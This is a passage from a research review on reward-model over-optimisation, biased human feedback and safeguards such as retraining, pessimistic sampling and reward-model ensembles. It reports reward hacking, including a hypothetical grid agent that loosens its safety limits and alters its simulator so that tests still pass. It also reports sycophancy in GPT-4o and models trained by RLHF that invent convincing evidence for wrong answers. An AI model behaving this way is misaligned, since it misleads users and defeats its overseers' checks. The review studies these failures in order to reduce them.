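The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish fast. It is much weaker evidence for the exact formula, because ln *M* fits almost as well as √ln *M*. The two are hard to tell apart partly because ln *M* only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 in this experiment, and a square root is nearly a straight line over that range. When label noise reversed about a third of the preferences, ln *M* fitted the smallest model very slightly better. For the two larger models, the advantage of √ln *M* was clearer when the labels had no noise.

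These fits concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the advice on where to stop. No people took part, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as next steps.

### When is a proxy guaranteed to be safe?

One possible alternative to an imperfect reward model that eventually misleads is a simplified reward that is incomplete but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines a proxy as **unhackable** if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

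"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all.

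That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0 points, while their true values are 0.6 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans:

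1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Mixing them in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best.
2. Any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture on this scale according to the true reward, and as good as some mixture according to the proxy.
3. If those two mixtures differ, the one halfway between them is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, which makes the proxy hackable.
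4. The mixtures must therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as it did for the robot that could not act at random. But language models choose words probabilistically, so the stricter result applies to them.

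Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very demanding. A single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would encounter both. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking, but doesn't show that harm is likely. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

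*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which counts optimisation of the proxy as reward hacking when it leaves true reward lower than under a chosen base policy. With the reference policy as the base, a policy just past the peak of the curves above is not yet reward hacking, because its true reward is still higher than the reference policy's. It is still over-optimised, because stopping earlier would have given better answers.

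### From worse answers to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this will change if AI systems become capable enough. They are concerned about objectives that score only outcomes, such as whether a disease has been cured, and not how the system achieved them.

They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the results of acting at random and of competently pursuing a random goal. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. On this view, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function is dangerous because it is competent, and it will do everything it can to produce some arbitrary state of the world, probably a terrible one.

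A more realistic example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator could forbid both changes, but only after thinking of them, and there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

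The main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × (a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome. Since most outcomes will turn out to be impossible, the objective has to identify many safe ones. Suppose values run from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimising a random objective achieves about 0.001. The second factor is then about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

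The proof relies on several strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds the policy that is truly best for that objective.
- Which outcomes are attainable has nothing to do with which ones the designer likes.
- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other.

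The last assumption is the furthest from how preference models work, since they all rely on similar solutions having similar utilities. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes form groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and in their simplified case a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. That step may not hold, because an operator could almost never produce one exact sequence of sensor readings but can usually get through a day without a blackout. If good outcomes form broad groups like this, far less information could be needed.

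Their estimate of the scale is also uncertain. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that an objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But in their own analysis, they measure the information needed to identify a safe outcome by how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough, however long a full description would be. The argument is most convincing where safe outcomes are extremely rare and have little in common.

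Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. If some of the policies that look equally good beforehand are in fact better than others, then there is some objective that, when optimised to a limited degree, gives better results than no optimisation, however little information the designer can supply. This agrees with the curves Gao and colleagues measured, where moderate optimisation helped even with small reward models.

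The assumption of a fixed objective fails when people keep giving feedback, as the engineer does when she compares each new batch of cars. Marklund and colleagues expect such feedback to reduce how much people must specify in advance, but do not establish when it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Their theorem also does not show what happens with a language model after training ends, because the model may no longer be maximising any objective.

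## What if the expert's judgements are inconsistent, biased or open to influence?

Regular feedback from the engineer corrects errors in the model of her preferences, but it does not help when the problem is her own judgement. People contradict themselves, disagree with one another and can be persuaded, and a model can fit their answers perfectly while giving its highest score to a poor solution.

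On a pure matter of taste, a person's judgement is the standard, so it can hardly be biased. Often, though, the judgement is used as a proxy for something else, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a car will sell, or what the person would decide after thinking for longer.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose the engineer prefers car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, explain how a sensible person can have such preferences. She may compare A with B and B with C on one quality, such as mass, but also consider a second quality when she compares A with C.

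A Bradley–Terry model still returns an answer. Say she compares each pair ten times, and picks A over B eight times, B over C eight times and C over A six times. The best fit gives these predictions:

| Pair | Her choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% |

The model ranks A first and C last, although she usually chose C over A. More answers in the same proportions would not change this. Roughly speaking, the fit removes the circular part of her preferences. She chose A over B, B over C and C over A at rates 30, 30 and 10 percentage points above an even split, which adds up to 70. Subtracting a third of that total from each leaves A about 7 points ahead of B, B about 7 points ahead of C, and A about 13 points ahead of C. If all three preferences were equally strong, the model would predict an even split for every pair,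 however strong her preferences were.

The winner also depends on which pairs the program shows her and how often, so an acquisition function can influence the result just by choosing the pairs. If the program showed her A and C a hundred times instead of ten, and she still chose C 60% of the time, C would win.

Asking her to rank all three cars at once is harder for her, but it avoids the circle, because a ranking cannot contain one.

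### Preferences that change during the search

Some of the best evidence on real experts comes from *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022), which gave two professional artists a tool for simplifying 3D models for three months. The tool removes polygons while trying to keep a model's appearance. In each round, the artists rated four versions of a model, and preferential Bayesian optimisation used the ratings to choose the next four.

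Only 16 of the 134 searches that went beyond the first round ended with a satisfactory model. Another 415 stopped after the first round, so the 134 were probably the harder cases. In a laboratory study with 20 people and simpler models, 97 of 200 searches succeeded. Ratings rarely improved during a search. Only four of the 79 laboratory searches that lasted at least four rounds showed a statistically significant rise.

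The researchers then asked the artists about some of their odder ratings. One artist had given two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said his ratings depended on what he had seen before, and he tended to give one model in each round a terrible mark. He also sometimes changed his objective partway through, for example deciding to accept more polygons for a better appearance. The other artist had given full marks to a wheel with a fault on the back, because the tool showed it from the front.

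The identical models show inconsistency and the wheel shows an oversight, but the change of objective may have been reasonable. The study did not compare the algorithm with another search method, so it cannot show how many of the failures came from the artists and how many from the algorithm, which had nine settings to adjust. Ou and colleagues suggest letting people save earlier results and return to them, and highlighting what has changed between rounds, but they had not yet tested either idea.

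If people form their preferences during the process, as Dutta and colleagues assume, the artist's new objective is progress, and early answers are provisional. A program could allow for this by giving recent answers more weight, but it would then need more answers.

Dutta and colleagues want the program to help develop the objective, and acknowledge that this could let it manipulate the expert. A program that helps an expert work out what she wants can also steer her towards something easier to deliver, and language models that failed at a goal have sometimes redefined it to be easier. They propose adding a second AI agent to alert the expert to any change in the objective that the program did not clearly communicate. This would catch a hidden change, but not a case where the program openly persuades her to accept a worse goal.

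People may not hold their judgements very firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

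This shows that people can invent reasons for a choice they never made, which is a concern for any method that learns from written remarks. It also suggests that many of the preferences were weak. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary data collection records the original choice and nobody swaps the answers.

Labelling mistakes harm reward models most when the two options have similar scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of training labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all their signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Accuracy on test pairs is a poor indicator of bad labels, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points.

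### Experts who want opposite things

Pooling answers from several experts creates another problem. Suppose a sports-car team and a family-car team of equal size compare three new designs. Both teams give the car they already make a utility of 1, but it is not among the options.

| Design | Sports team | Family team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Middling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy | −6 | 2 | −2 |

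The sports team picks the middling car over the light one only 12% of the time, but the family team does so almost always. When their choices are pooled, the middling car is picked over the light one 56% of the time. It is also picked over the heavy one 56% of the time, and the light and heavy cars tie. A Bradley–Terry model fits these pooled rates exactly by scoring the middling car 0.23 points above the other two.

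An optimiser would therefore choose the middling car, although both teams would rather keep the car they have. The small gap in scores also suggests that nobody minds much which car wins, when both teams have strong views. Collecting more comparisons of the same three cars would only make the model more confident. Wu cites research that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples in preference data, caused by systematic factors rather than random error.

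There are several alternatives to averaging:

- **Separate models.** The program fits one model per team and recommends two cars. This works well when each group can have its own solution, as users of a chatbot can.
- **Voting.** The light car wins as soon as the sports team has one more member than the family team. The family team then gets a car it values at −6.
- **Protecting the worst-off.** The program picks the option whose lowest utility for any team is highest. If the current car were on the list, it would win with a 1. But this rule needs both teams' utilities on a common scale, which comparisons do not provide.
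- **Negotiation.** The program reports the disagreement, and the teams settle it or ask for new designs.

Separate models and the worst-off rule also require the program to know, or work out, which team gave each answer.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit all of ChatGPT's users, of whom there were 500 million a week in April 2025. The company planned to offer several personalities and was exploring ways to gather democratic feedback on the default. However, a personalised system that learns what one user likes to hear can also learn to flatter that user.

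### Small biases and strong optimisation

Disagreements between judges can partly cancel out, but biases they share do not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. A **sycophantic** answer flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong.

Optimisation can turn a slight bias in the judges into a large bias in the policy's answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it 20% of the time. Judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time, so a reward model that matches their preference exactly scores agreement 0.2 points higher. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). The policy then agrees 65% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β =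 0.05. Best-of-16 sampling from the reference policy would return an agreeing answer 97% of the time if every such answer outscored every correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove general conditions under which optimising against a learned reward increases agreement with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Optimisation can't increase agreement if the reference policy never agrees with a false belief. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement over correction.

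One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect these answers, and the penalty would not reduce the rate below the original 20%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

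OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

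The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI did not publish tests that separated the effect of each change, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

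Such a bias is hard to catch before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user feedback. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users liked the answers, so it was unlikely to reveal that they liked them for the wrong reasons.

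OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. In its first note on the episode, it also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes a model better at persuading people that wrong answers are right. In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and in the other it wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with relevant experience had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

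| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely improved. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made self-contradictory arguments less often. On the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless.

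*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the cause. It found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could only reward answers that sounded right, and the language model could not learn to answer correctly.

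Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the learned score rose. So the missing text explains much of the original result, and the choice of model or the reasoning probably explains some of the rest.

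Their ICLR blog post does not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short too. The original judges did accept more wrong answers, but the figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest when neither the policy nor the reward model can tell which answer is right, because persuasion is then the easiest way to get a higher score.

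Replacing the people with language models would not remove the problem. Wu told each of 13 models which answer it had chosen and then pressed it to switch. The typical model switched about 91% of the time.

### How far expertise helps

Ou, Mayer and Butz expected people with more expertise to get better results from a guided search and to be happier with them. They recruited 60 people, 20 for each of three tasks: summarising text, correcting the colours of photographs and simplifying 3D models. The program showed four options per round and used a version of EUBO adapted to rankings.

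Ou and colleagues found that novices did as well as experienced people on objective measures, such as how closely a simplified 3D model resembled the original. Experienced people tended to explore more options, and novices were significantly more satisfied. The search seems to have made up for much of the skill that the novices lacked.

These results call for caution because each task had only 20 participants, which left few at each level of expertise, and the levels were relative to the others in the study. Automatic measures may also miss what experts care about. In the earlier study of 3D models, the professional artists' ratings reflected technical qualities that beginners may overlook, such as how neatly the edges of the polygons line up. The artists' lower success rate may be partly due to higher standards and harder models. A novice's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a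 search has found a good solution.

Expertise also did not prevent simple mistakes. A professional artist missed the fault on the back of the wheel, and students who knew Python accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training. Experts were more useful at OpenAI, where some noticed a problem that did not show up in the ratings, but the company gave their doubts less weight than the users' approval.

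Consulting an expert in every round reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the engineer is choosing a car that has to sell, and her estimate of a design's appeal varies by about 1 point from day to day. Averaging 100 independent estimates reduces that error to about 0.1 points. If she also overrates sleek cars by half a point, her average for a sleek car will still be about half a point too high.

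The search can make matters worse by offering the expert more sleek cars. She prefers them, her answers reinforce the model, and the next batch is sleeker still. The model predicts her choices well, so she has no reason to object. The mistake could show up in sales figures, but not in further comparisons by her.

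## Which safeguards reduce over-optimisation, and by how much?

Most safeguards either bring the learned score closer to what the judges would have said or limit how far the optimiser relies on it. Neither approach removes biases the judges share, because neither uses an outside signal, such as sales figures, that could expose them. The reported gains come from different models, tasks and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the safeguards.

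### Fresh comparisons and retraining

Developers can collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers and train the reward model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much this helps a small language model. They ran four rounds, each with three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one.
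2. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. It had 70 million parameters in most tests and 160 million in others.
3. They optimised a policy with 410 million parameters against the new reward model, using PPO.

Most versions were repeated with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats, ending below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, whether the reward model was trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or all comparisons so far.

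Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The version that used only the latest comparisons had no more data than the first round, so its improvement must have come from comparing more relevant answers. Pooling used up to four times as much data, which may explain why it did better still. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the extra data probably mattered more here than it would for a developer who already has 100,000 comparisons.

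Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most robust choice. This discards the policy's progress, but the pooled comparisons preserve the judges' verdicts on its mistakes. When training continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their variety, so training had little to select from. Starting from a blend of the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement but could not recover the worst runs.

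Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every option Wolf and colleagues tried. A gold reward model also scores consistently, so the experiment doesn't test what happens with judges who tire or change their minds.

Guided revision includes this safeguard by design.

### Limiting how much likelier an answer can become

Retraining requires new judgements. A developer who cannot get any can still select answers less greedily.

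Best-of-*n* can make an answer up to *n* times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it can multiply the reward model's mean squared error by up to *n*. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is 0.01, that error could reach 0.1 with 100 samples and 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. With too few samples, however, a good answer may never turn up. Both risks depend on *n*, and Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of *n* can always achieve the best possible result.

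Their alternative, **InferenceTimePessimism**, uses a second setting, β, to control how far the method trusts high scores:

1. The policy writes *N* answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program gives each answer a weight of (score − cut-off)/β, or zero if the score is below the cut-off. It chooses the cut-off that makes the average weight 1.
3. It goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first answer it accepts. This procedure is called rejection sampling.

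The weight is roughly how many times likelier the answer becomes. It rises in a straight line with the score, whereas the KL-penalised policy multiplies an answer's odds by an exponential of its score. Take the trick that appears in one answer in a thousand, and suppose it scores 10 while all other answers score 0. At β = 1, the cut-off is −0.99, so the trick has a weight of 10.99 and every other answer a weight of 0.99. The method returns the trick 1.1% of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, and a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight 1 gives it 96% of the time. (The two penalties measure drift differently, so a β of 1 does not mean quite the same thing in each.)

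The method would return the answer just as rarely even if the answer deserved its 10 points. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the answer's share to 10% in either case.

With the right β, the method's expected quality falls short of a better policy's by at most a constant times √(*C* × mean squared error), where *C* is the coverage measure from the earlier lower bound. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 1,000 cuts this bound by a factor of about 32, but cuts the corresponding bound for best-of-*n* by a factor of only about 10, even with an ideal *n*.

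The guarantee assumes that scores lie within a known range, that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference policy's answers, and that the reference policy gives good answers reasonably often. The right β depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, and developers rarely know either. More samples can still reduce quality, though not below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the model.

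| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made almost no difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the method, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept *n* at 8,192. Tuning *n* too might have removed most of the method's advantage. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong questions suit best-of-*n* unusually well, and that a finer measure, such as whether each proof is correct, would show a larger difference.

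### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative, because it holds back all unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Block is an author of both papers. Their own method, published in April 2026, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model:

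1. The policy answers a set of training prompts. Nobody needs to label the answers.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for these typical answers.
3. At selection time, the program measures how badly the predictor does on each candidate. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the typical ones.
4. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the learned score, and picks the answer with the highest result.

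Penalising uncertainty reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a system for reaching situations where its predictions fail. An acquisition function also seeks out uncertainty, because the engineer's next answer can resolve it. Best-of-*n* collects no further answers, so the same uncertainty counts against a candidate.

The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to *n* = 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives accuracy at the best *n*, followed by accuracy at *n* = 512.

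| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K. The 15.5% figure compares the combined method at its best number of samples with the reward model alone at 512 samples. With 512 samples for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also describe accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, although it falls by 1.5 points from its peak.

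On the two unfamiliar tests, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores. The method therefore limited the damage from a reward model that had stopped being useful, but did not make its scores useful again. A developer would need some correct answers to find out whether the reward model was still useful.

The penalty depends on an answer's form as well as its substance. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong solution that ignored the requested format, and the penalty dropped it to 996th place. Typical answers to these problems follow the format, so familiarity is a useful guide to quality here. It would be a poor guide for an invented citation in the usual style, or for a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

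A more accurate predictor can be a worse safeguard. A full-size predictor reproduced the features with about half the error of the smaller ones but led to lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues explain that it also predicted unusual answers well, so it no longer flagged them. The choice of features mattered even more. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 samples never rose above 74.9%.

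### Tuning how hard to optimise

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and find out where optimisation stops helping. A KL penalty limits optimisation too, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it had much the same effect as stopping early, so the developer still has to decide where to stop.

**HedgeTune**, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose, makes this decision from a set of answers that have both a learned score and a measure of true quality. People can supply the true quality, or a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every answer. The calculation weights each rank *u*, from 0 to 1, by the density behind the formula for best-of-*n*'s drift. The average true quality for any *n* is therefore

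∫ (true quality at rank *u*) × *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) d*u*

One labelled set gives the whole curve, without a new experiment for each *n*. HedgeTune then searches for the point where the curve's slope is zero.

Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank for the bottom 95% of answers, but is zero for the top 5%, which all use a trick. The integral comes to *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95^(*n*+1):

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 50 |
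|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

HedgeTune would choose four samples. A developer who fixed *n* in advance might have picked 16 because the computing budget allowed it, and got worse results than with no selection. General rules, such as setting the KL budget from the number of comparisons, do not account for where this particular reward model goes wrong.

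HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-*n*. Soft best-of-*n* picks one of the *n* answers at random, favouring higher scores, and HedgeTune sets how strongly. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of samples at random around a chosen average. If scores are spread evenly, its drift is within about 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average learned score.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the reward model misleading only for the top 5% of scores. Soft best-of-*n* with the best setting achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on a gold model's labels, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. A well-chosen setting kept quality at its peak where over-optimisation occurred, but the best setting was no optimisation at all where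 the reward model was misleading throughout.

The labelled answers have to include some from the top of the ranking, so it helps to label extra high-scoring ones. The best of 1,000 answers usually falls in the top 0.1%, and 200 randomly chosen answers will probably include none that high, so they are little use for estimating what happens at *n* = 1,000. Searching for a zero slope assumes that the curve has only one turning point. The rare-trick example showed that this can be false, so it is safer to plot the whole curve. The setting applies only to one policy, one reward model and one mix of prompts, so a developer who changes any of them needs to calibrate again.

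Unlike the other safeguards, HedgeTune can also show when the judges' shared biases start to do harm, as long as its curve is based on a measure of true quality from outside the judging process, such as sales figures.

### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a trick that fools one may not fool the rest. Suppose three models score answer A at 9, 2 and 1, and all three score answer B at 3. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining such scores:

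- **Averaging** gives A 4 and B 3, so A wins on the strength of one enthusiastic model.
- **Worst-case scoring** takes the lowest score. A gets 1 and B gets 3.
- **Uncertainty weighting** subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, A gets −2.3 and B still gets 3.

Averaging is the least cautious way to combine reward models, but it can still reduce over-optimisation substantially. If one model in five overrates a rare answer by 10 points and the others score it correctly, the average overrates it by 2. At β = 1, KL-penalised training raises that answer's share from 0.1% to 0.7%, compared with 96% if the faulty model were used alone.

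Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds on the same data, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, combining the five models' scores raised the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation, while two more cautious ways of combining them did not. In PPO training, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited the final score.

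Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-*n* beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

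Combining scores also takes some care, because comparisons do not fix the zero point. One model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another, so the lowest score would always come from the second. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each model to keep the sum of its scores for each pair of answers close to zero.

Ensembles of reward models still failed when every member rewarded the same feature. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to about half after training against five reward models with different pretraining. Summaries doubled in length. When trained for factual accuracy instead, a model wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. The five reward models' scores agreed in each case, so neither using the lowest score nor penalising disagreement could have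 helped much.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If three judges all give a long answer 2 points too many, their scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and no judge had made an error. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share, which averaging already partly cancels.

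Averaging helps less as errors become more alike. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models in one audit were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that the others share.

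Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that KL-penalised training on an average of reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of models grows, provided the models' errors share no bias. Adding more models does not remove a shared bias.

Judges from different companies don't necessarily have different weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics against the average judgement of four language models: the one in training and three frozen models from other developers. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average judgement kept improving. This doesn't prove that all four shared a flaw, because a model can also raise the average by exploiting one judge heavily.

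Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit on real answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a typical single judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Averaged scores also exaggerated the quality of the chosen answers less than single judges' scores did, and this gain was clearer than the gain in accuracy.

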